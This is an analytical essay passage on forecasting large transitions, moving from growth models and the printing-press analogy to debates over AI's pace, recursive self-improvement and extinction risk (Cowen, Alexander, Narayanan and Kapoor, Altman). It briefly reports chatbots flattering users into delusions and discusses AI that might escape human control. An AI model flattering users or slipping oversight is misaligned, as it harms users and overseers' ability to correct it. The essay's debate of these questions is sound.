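A defender can reply that the size of forecasting errors may be predictable even when their direction is not. Suppose a builder has estimated the cost of twenty jobs, and the final costs typically differed from her estimates by 30 per cent and were above them as often as below. A customer can't tell from her record whether the next job will cost more or less than she estimates, but has good reason to keep some money in reserve. Similarly, a historian might know that forecasts of social change are usually badly wrong without knowing what the next one will get wrong.

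This reply answers the charge of self-refutation, but it needs data that hardly exist. Historians would need comparable forecasts made before several earlier transitions and a common scale for measuring their errors. Farmer and Lafond could measure errors in cost forecasts because they had thousands of forecasts and an obvious unit. A forecast like Berthold's has no such unit. Old errors will also be a poor guide to new ones unless the process that produces them stays much the same.

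Estimating the typical size of forecasting errors also takes many cases. If the errors follow a bell curve, three cases give a 95 per cent range for the true typical size from about half to about six times the measured figure. Twenty cases narrow the range to between about three-quarters and one and a half times, but nobody has records of forecasts made before each of twenty changes on the scale of printing.

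The closest attempt concerns economic growth. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were "hardly foreseen" and asks what the long record implies about future changes. He models gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, back to 10,000 BC. Leaving out depreciation and random shocks, his equation is

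growth rate = s × Yᴮ,

where Y is world product and s is a constant. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so doubling the economy raises its growth rate by a factor of 2^0.55, or nearly one and a half.

The shocks give each forecast a range instead of a single value. Most of the actual figures fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the ranges. Only a fifth would fall there if the ranges were the right width, so the model seems to overstate the uncertainty in most periods.

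This makes the model look reliable, but the model also implies that world product will become infinite, with 2047 as the median year and a probability of only about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that it never happens. Roodman knows that infinite output is physically impossible, and takes the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest. A range based on past errors doesn't account for the possibility that the equation will stop applying. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used a similar equation to predict an infinite human population on Friday 13 November 2026, but as Sandberg points out, population has not fitted that curve since about 1970.

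### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson tried to forecast the speed of the next transition from the speeds of earlier ones. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised several times up to 2000) describes history as a few long periods, or modes, each with its own steady growth rate. This is the only model in Sandberg's survey that includes several past singularities, in the sense of phase transitions.

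Hanson prefers a version with three modes of economic growth. He adds the growth of animal brains as a possible earlier mode, although brain size is not a measure of production.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | About 550 million years ago | Not applicable |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million years ago | About 150 times |
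| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 140 times |

The industrial figures look odd because the world economy was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In his model, industry takes over from farming so gradually that the economy in 2000 was still halfway between the two.

The model fits 54 estimates of world product with an average error of 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a simple curve that goes to infinity. Hanson then assumes that the next mode will speed up growth about as much as an earlier one did. Since 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, repeating the step from farming to industry gives a doubling time of

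329 ÷ 144 ≈ 2.3 weeks.

Repeating the other two steps gives 2.1 and 1.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The agreement is striking, but it rests on very few transitions. We can see the problem by treating each acceleration, measured in doublings of speed, as a random draw from the same bell curve and calculating a 95 per cent range for the next draw.

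| Accelerations used | Range for the next doubling time |
|---|---|
| Hunting to farming, and farming to industry | About 1½ hours to 7 years |
| The same two, plus brains to hunting | About 3½ days to 7 weeks |
| All four in Hanson's alternative model | About 3 hours to 480 years |

The alternative model sums four exponential curves and fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent. It has an extra mode between farming and industry, so its accelerations vary much more. The apparent precision therefore depends on the choice of model and on whether brain size belongs in the series.

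Hanson's forecast of the doubling time changed as he revised his work. In a June 1998 email, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), he gave a range of one month to four years. In the May 2000 revision, he gave about two weeks. In the final version that December (Hanson, 2000), he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days, not years.

Hanson also tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The alternative model predicted that world product would grow 35-fold over the next century, and the actual figure was 37. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the takeover by industry in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed, so he concluded that the model was better at predicting speeds than dates.

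Later growth has been slower than the preferred model predicted. In that model, the economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the farming and industrial rates, with equal weights in 2020. Farming's rate is almost zero, so the doubling time in 2020 should be about twice the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years. For the two decades before that, the model gives a doubling time of about 13 years. By Roodman's figures, world product took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

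Some economists doubt that steady growth is exponential. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts instead of equal percentages. If it starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, it reaches 200 after fifty years, whereas growth of 2 per cent a year would take it to 269. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that the additive model gives useful long-term forecasts and the exponential one does not. Productivity is not the same as world product, so this does not refute Hanson directly. Philippon's model also needs occasional breaks, around 1650, 1830 and 1930, when the yearly gains became larger, and three breaks are too few to say much about a fourth.

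Even a correct forecast of economic growth would leave most of the future unknown. Someone in 1700 who knew that the economy would one day double every 15 years could not have deduced railways or trade unions from that.

### Dewar's lessons for the internet

In a paper, RAND researcher James Dewar used printing to forecast the effects of computer networks. He argued that the press was the first true one-to-many medium, because it let one author reach thousands of readers, and that networked computers were the first true many-to-many medium. He expected changes as profound as those that followed printing, and thought it might take decades to see them clearly. He also expected the unintended consequences to be more important than the intended ones. He called the paper "speculation of the highest order".

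Some of Dewar's predictions are specific enough to check. He expected that by 2010 about half of American households would have a computer and 30 per cent would be connected to the network, up from 28 and 11 per cent. Roughly three-quarters had a computer that year, and about 70 per cent had internet access at home. He correctly predicted that networks would become widespread, but his deliberately conservative figures were far too low.

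Dewar was more impressive on reference books. He described an "Internet book" that a large group of people would build together, constantly update and fill with links. Wikipedia, which began three years later, matches this closely. He presented the idea as something networks made possible rather than a firm prediction, and said he was uncomfortable guessing its social effects.

He was mostly wrong about copyright. Drawing on an essay by the internet activist John Perry Barlow, he wrote that it "will not work on networked computers". File sharing cost record companies a lot of money in the following years, but courts shut down Napster, the best-known service, in 2001, and copyright holders now license music and films to streaming services. Barlow had also predicted that encryption would become the main protection for such works. Streaming services do use encryption, but they also rely on copyright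 law.

Dewar's main policy advice was to regulate the internet as little as possible. He argued that the countries that regulated printing least had gained the most, while those that suppressed it fell behind. The comparison is weak even for printing, because those countries also differed in script, religion and government. Strict control also did not prevent China from benefiting from the internet. Despite heavy censorship, its economy grew quickly and produced some of the world's largest internet companies, though it might have done even better with an open network.

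He also recommended small experiments and a deliberate search for unintended consequences. This advice is easier to defend than minimal regulation because it does not depend on knowing which way events will go. If forecasts are likely to be badly wrong, it makes sense to try things on a small scale and watch what happens. Minimal regulation is a good policy only if the benefits of leaving people alone turn out to exceed the harms.

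Dewar accepted that unintended consequences might upset "even historical parallels", including his own. Ord (2022), writing about the atomic bomb, suggests treating such a history as another traveller's account of a nearby land, not as a map. The history of printing helped Dewar in this way when it led him to ask how networks might change reference books, but it was a less reliable guide to what governments should do.

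His model for experimentation was the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose working groups develop technical standards in public and test them on the internet before adopting them. Engineers can drop a standard that fails, but governments would find it much harder to withdraw a medium that millions of people already use. Small experiments therefore help most before a technology has spread, when its larger effects may not have appeared yet.

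## What does the printing comparison tell us about artificial intelligence?

Governments and companies have to make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) without knowing its larger effects, and many writers look to printing for guidance. The comparison works best if people continue to understand and direct AI, as in a soft singularity, because the history of printing has no example of machines that direct events themselves.

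### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI belongs with earlier inventions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They use "normal" even for technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy and society, but over decades.

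Their main reason is that a technology goes through four stages before it has much effect. Researchers develop a method, companies build products from it, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own delays, so faster progress in the laboratory does little to speed up the last one. In slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan compares AI with the slow electrification of factories.

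A company can offer a new AI feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 guide to *AI as Normal Technology* reported that almost a year after the release of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite figures, repeated in oliviahelens's Substack post *AI is Not Normal Technology*, showing that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. These figures date from 2025 or earlier, so they describe the start of adoption and may be a poor guide to its later speed.

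Printing is a poor guide to how quickly AI reaches people. After fifty years of printing, only a minority of European cities had a press, but anyone with a phone can try a new AI model on the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor think this easy access has made adoption only slightly faster, though it feels much faster because people have to decide immediately whether to use each new feature. Printing may be a better guide to the later stages of adoption, since newspapers had to wait for regular postal services and official permission, no matter how many presses there were.

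Slow change can still be surprising. Narayanan and Kapoor think powerful technologies typically have unpredictable social effects, because these effects arise from how people and technology interact. They note that most observers were surprised by AI companions and by the delusions that some users developed after chatbots flattered them, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened when they wrote. They had expected chatbots to cause some mental health problems, but they distinguish this from predicting which problems would appear. Similarly, Berthold of Henneberg foresaw that heresy would be printed, but not that permanent rival churches would form.

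A 2021 essay by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, "What 2026 looks like", allows a rare direct comparison between predictions about AI technology and predictions about its social effects. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, judge that his predictions about the technology were eerily accurate. His predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. The same gap appeared in the scores of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, though one essay is weak evidence by itself.

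### More like print than steam

A second group compares AI with printing more directly. One of its members is Cosma Shalizi, who had earlier placed the Singularity in the industrial revolution. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that people misunderstand large models, such as those behind chatbots, when they treat them as intelligent agents. It classes the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have produced.

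A market price is a useful summary that leaves out nearly all the detail. If a frost destroys half the coffee crop, the price rises and drinkers buy less, although few have heard about the frost. Farrell and colleagues think a large model summarises human writing in a similar way, and can also rearrange it. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants' letters, and on the judgement of the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

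On this view, AI's effects should differ from those of steam or electricity, which are not cultural technologies. That conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite comparison, electricity. A forecaster who compares AI to electricity will watch for a long delay before productivity rises, while one who compares it to print will watch what people believe and who gets paid for writing. Both could be right about different effects, but a forecaster who uses only one comparison will probably miss some effects that the other would suggest.

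Even with the right comparison, a forecaster may not be able to predict which way an effect will go. Large models are most accurate on what is common in their training data, so they might make culture more uniform. But Farrell and colleagues also suggest that people could use several models with different perspectives to make it more varied. They note that earlier thinkers disagreed in the same way about markets and bureaucracies. Max Weber feared that these would make life uniform, while John Stuart Mill hoped that trade would introduce people to other ways of living.

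History is more helpful about remedies. Editors, peer review and libel law reduced some of the harm that print could do, but people had to campaign for them and keep revising them. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) restates the argument and calls AI another stage in the "Long Industrial Revolution".

### Machines that can act

Unlike a press, which can't decide what to print, an AI agent can take a goal from a user, choose a first step, carry it out with other software and use the result to choose the next one. The first widely used agents of this kind appeared in 2025, around the time Farrell and colleagues published their article.

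They defined an intelligent agent more strictly, as something that perceives a changing world, revises its picture of that world and forms new goals. They saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do this, but thought existing machines were very far from it. In their account, large models merely generated likely text and images without any idea of truth.

This description of how the models work doesn't establish what they can do. A chess program only carries out calculations, but it can still beat a player who knows this. A program that turns a model's text into commands can change files or send messages, whether or not the model has any concept of truth. Farrell and colleagues may be right about the models but still underestimate the systems people build from them.

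The ability to act is not enough to make AI cause a hard singularity. A printer's apprentice also chose his own next step, but the master could check his work and dismiss him. An AI agent is like the apprentice as long as people can understand its work and stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI under control even without solving alignment, the problem of giving it the goals its makers intend, and that control doesn't seem particularly hard. They may be right, but the history of printing doesn't support their view, because presses had no goals of their own.

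The critic oliviahelens accepts that the prediction of slow change in the labour market is probably closer to right than wrong. She thinks the more important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, and she thinks it might. A slow change could do this, just as a slow takeoff can end in a hard singularity.

### Machines that improve machines

Printing technique hardly changed between 1500 and 1800. Presses spread much knowledge, but very little of it was about building better presses. AI is different because developers use it to write the software and run the experiments that produce the next AI. If this feedback, known as recursive self-improvement, becomes strong enough, it would cause the intelligence explosion that Good described.

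Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect recursive self-improvement to produce superintelligence. They argue that the main limits on powerful AI are laws, institutions and the time that real-world tests take, and that an AI can't remove those limits by redesigning itself. They admit in a footnote, however, that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve it. Their account of diffusion might still hold in that case, but the comparison with electricity would be much weaker.

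Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies an important step in their reasoning: each advance in AI must wait until people have widely used the previous one, because developers need experience from real use to find out what to improve. The post also raises a possible objection. An AI that became extremely good at programming might acquire general skills in planning and learning, and so need much less feedback when it moved to other fields.

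How much feedback AI would need surely depends on the field. A programmer can test code in seconds, but a doctor testing whether a drug prevents strokes has to wait for patients to have them. AI research is mostly code and experiments on computers, so it could speed up well before medicine or government. This is why the evidence about AI research matters so much for this dispute.

### Altman's gentle singularity

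Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, combines the two positions in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence, but he expected people in the 2030s still to love their families and swim in lakes. He argued that wonders soon become routine and that "the singularity happens bit by bit".

Under the definitions used here, Altman describes a hard singularity with a soft takeoff, because superhuman intelligence causes it. His title suggests a soft singularity instead. He called the use of AI tools in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He reported that scientists already said AI made them two or three times as productive, and imagined a decade's research taking a year or even a month.

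He bases his expectation of a gentle transition on ordinary technologies. He notes that people found new jobs after the industrial revolution, and writes that an exponential curve looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back. Kelly made the same point, though he used it to dismiss Kurzweil's singularity. The curve's shape explains why change can feel manageable to people living through it, but change that feels manageable can still end badly.

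Altman also imagines a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago, who would think modern jobs were fake. The farmer would have to understand a good deal about those jobs to form that opinion, so the example fits a soft singularity better than a hard one. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to convince readers everything would be fine when the default outcome was clearly not fine. Altman does call for solving alignment before making superintelligence cheap and widely available, but his comparison with the industrial revolution gives no reason to think the singularity will stay gentle if alignment isn't solved.

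### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence on AI self-improvement comes from the companies that would benefit from it. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an outside assessment might give a different number. Even so, this differs from printing, because a press could not do any of the work of designing presses.

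Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that reports its tests of the model, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. This may seem inconsistent with the 26 per cent, but it isn't. Suppose that Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly, and that people did the rest at their old speed. The whole would then take 74 per cent of the original time, so research would go

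1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast.

Under this assumption, even an infinitely fast AI would have to do half the work to double the pace. The calculation assumes that 26 per cent of the work takes 26 per cent of the time, which may be wrong, and it leaves out any help Claude gives people with the rest. But it shows why AI can do a large share of the work and speed it up only modestly.

An acceleration also has to keep itself going. Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, judge that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for that. A simple model helps to explain the condition. Suppose that each improvement in AI leads to f further improvements of the same size, each of which leads to f more. One original improvement then produces a total of

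1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − f),

as long as f is below 1. If f is 0.3, the total is about 1.4. At 0.6 it is 2.5, and at 0.9 it is 10. If f reaches 1, the total has no limit.

The results so far support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the present, since AI is contributing a lot to research without causing an explosion. They are less reassuring about the next few years. In this model, the total rises from 1.4 to only 2.5 while f doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, then grows much faster as f approaches 1. Researchers who measured only the total might therefore get little warning of the acceleration. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent also took just six months, far faster than factories installed electric motors.

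### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, used printing to argue about what people should do. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he responded to people who feared that AI might destroy humanity. Much of the argument comes down to five steps:

1. Nobody at the beginning of printing or fossil fuels had much idea of the changes they would bring.
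2. Nobody can foresee the longer-term results of AI either, so every specific scenario, including human extinction, is a "distant possibility".
3. Earlier technologies brought terrible things as well as good ones, but people were right to go ahead with them.
4. The stability that most living Americans have known is ending anyway, so no choice will preserve it.
5. So people should "take the plunge" and at least get the benefits of AI.

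Cowen adds that if America waits, China may lead instead. He is not against safety research, and has funded some of it.

Step 1 is too strong. Several people foresaw important effects of printing, and some warned about the harm Cowen has in mind when he mentions the Wars of Religion. His claim is more plausible for printing's final effects, since nobody in 1485 could have predicted Mao's Little Red Book. But the people who worry about AI don't claim to know what its effects will be in five centuries.

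New Savanna's *ChatGPT on printing, arithmetic, the clockwork universe, and the steam engine* (2023) makes a different objection, that Cowen does not distinguish inventing ideas from spreading them. Its example is Arabic numerals, which Europeans had before the printing press but which printed manuals taught to many more people. Some changes that Cowen credits to printing may therefore owe as much to the ideas that printers spread as to the press itself. The distinction also limits the comparison with AI, which may produce new ideas as well as distribute old ones.

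Step 3 relies on hindsight. Cowen is confident that anyone redoing history would choose to have the printing press, and most people today would agree, but they know how it turned out, and their ancestors survived the wars. A good result also doesn't prove the decision was wise when people made it. A man who drives home drunk and arrives safely has still taken a foolish risk. And if an invention had killed everybody, no one would be left to look back on it, so the record of past inventions could not include one.

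### Alexander's reply

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy he describes is to reason that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. People would not know what it was going to do, but they would not conclude that it was safe.

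Alexander considers three ways of rescuing Cowen's argument. One is to start from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture began, and none has killed everyone. He replies that a more intelligent species has replaced a less intelligent one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* replaced *Homo habilis*, and that the newcomer wiped out its predecessor each time.

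The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that turns both records into probabilities. If something has happened in s out of n comparable cases, and the observer knew nothing beforehand, its probability in the next case is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

- Inventions: (0 + 1) ÷ (100 + 2) ≈ 1 per cent
- Successor species: (12 + 1) ÷ (12 + 2) ≈ 93 per cent

The answer depends almost entirely on the reference class. Alexander's own class is doubtful, because some of the species in it lived alongside each other for hundreds of thousands of years and none of them designed its successor. But he used it to show that Cowen needed a reason for preferring one class to another. Even the lower figure would be an alarming chance of everyone on Earth dying.

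Another possible defence is to count scenarios, but the result depends on how people choose to divide up the future. If only one of a hundred AI scenarios involves extinction, the risk might seem to be 1 per cent. Alexander points out that he could lower the estimated danger from the starship in the same way, just by inventing more peaceful motives for the aliens.

The third is that people should assume a danger doesn't exist until somebody proves it does. Alexander compares this with the early days of the coronavirus, when doctors said there was no evidence that it spread between people, although nobody had yet studied whether it did. He thinks people without proof should make their best guess. When he wrote, his own was a 33 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction.

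Alexander goes too far in proposing that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. If a bag contains one ball of unknown colour, this rule gives the ball a 50 per cent chance of being red, 50 per cent of being blue and 50 per cent of being yellow, which adds up to 150 per cent. The rule has the same flaw as counting scenarios, because the answer depends on the wording of the question.

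### What was left of the disagreement

In *Thursday assorted links* (2023), Cowen called Alexander's post a "gross misrepresentation". He complained that Alexander had ignored historical reasoning in general, the argument about China, and his claim that AI was happening anyway. He also thought people would have to see more progress before they could make AI safer. Alexander replied, and wrote in *Open Thread 270* that part of the discussion was about whether he had misunderstood Cowen's original post.

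Cowen has a point. He argued that stopping AI would also lead to an uncertain future, just as uncertain as continuing, so he was not simply concluding that AI is safe because its effects are unknown. To refute him, a critic has to compare the dangers of both choices, and Alexander's post barely discusses the dangers of stopping.

But Cowen's defence weakens another part of his argument. He appeals to Knightian uncertainty, which the economist Frank Knight distinguished from risk because nobody knows the odds. If nobody knows the odds of extinction, Cowen can't call it a "distant possibility", because that means the odds are low. Uncertainty great enough to rule out the pessimists' arguments would also rule out his confident predictions in favour of going ahead, such as that AI will bring immense benefits and may prolong American power.

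His later work contains more forecasts than his "radical agnosticism" of 2023 would suggest. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) argued that unproductive parts of the economy, many of them run or subsidised by government, tend to grow as a share of it and will adopt AI slowly. In May 2026 he told an audience in New York that AI would not cause mass unemployment but would change most jobs, according to Fortune (2026). That summer, he answered "Not much" when a friend asked what could stop AI or slow it significantly.

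He has also challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could act on. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that such people have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chip company Nvidia. This advice is consistent with their fears, because somebody who expects AI companies to prosper until a catastrophe has good reason to buy their shares, and no investment would pay off after human extinction. Share prices therefore can't easily show which side is right.

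### Collingridge's dilemma

Cowen's remark that people need to see more progress first describes half of a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know which changes it needs. By the time they find out, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

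The effects of printing were hard to predict at first, and by the time they were clear, they were hard to control. When Berthold issued his edict, hardly anyone could have told him which books would matter. By the time the bishops met at Trent, they knew which ideas had spread but could no longer stop them.

AI may become hard to remove sooner than printing did, because companies can put a new model into use almost immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that dependence still takes years to develop, since organisations first have to rearrange their work around the technology. If so, governments have longer to act than one would guess from the number of users. Recursive self-improvement would shorten that time, because AI would change while governments were still studying its effects.

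The dilemma does not make control hopeless. Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to correct if they prove mistaken, which is close to Dewar's advice to begin with small experiments. The dilemma is also a reason to gather information early, for example by making companies report accidents, because a discovery is more useful before a technology is entrenched than after.

### Choosing a policy without a forecast

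Robust decision-making applies a similar idea to policy. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts test each policy in many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and prefer a policy that does reasonably well in most of them. The usual approach is to predict the most likely future and choose the best policy for it.

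The table gives invented scores for two AI policies, where a higher number is better. Under the first, companies release each model as soon as it is ready. Under the second, they release it to a few users, test it and then decide whether to release it more widely.

| Policy | AI is mostly beneficial | Harm appears gradually | Harm is sudden and irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 100 | 40 | −200 |
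| Release in stages | 80 | 70 | −50 |

One way to compare the policies is by regret, the difference between a policy's score and the best score available in the same future. The greatest regret is 150 points for releasing at once, in the third future, and 20 points for releasing in stages, in the first. Someone who wants to avoid a very large mistake would therefore release in stages.

This doesn't require a forecast, but a good enough forecast could change the decision. If the second and third futures are equally likely, releasing at once has the higher average score only when the first future is more than about 82 per cent likely. Someone who is really uncertain about AI can't claim to know that it is that likely.

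Cowen's argument about China seriously challenges this result. Suppose that releasing in stages lets a less careful rival take the lead, which lowers that policy's score in the third future from −50 to −250. The greatest regret is then 50 points for releasing in stages and 30 for releasing at once, so releasing at once becomes the preferred policy. The dispute between Cowen and his critics therefore depends more on whether a cautious country or company can still influence AI's effects than on whether anyone can predict them.

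Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing institutions to react quickly to harm they didn't foresee. Resilience suits the second future, because people can notice a gradual harm and respond. In the third, people would have no chance to recover, so a government that takes that future seriously also needs some way to prevent it.

A table of possible futures can include only those somebody has thought of. Resilience has an advantage here, because an official whose job is to investigate unexpected effects doesn't need to know in advance what they will be.
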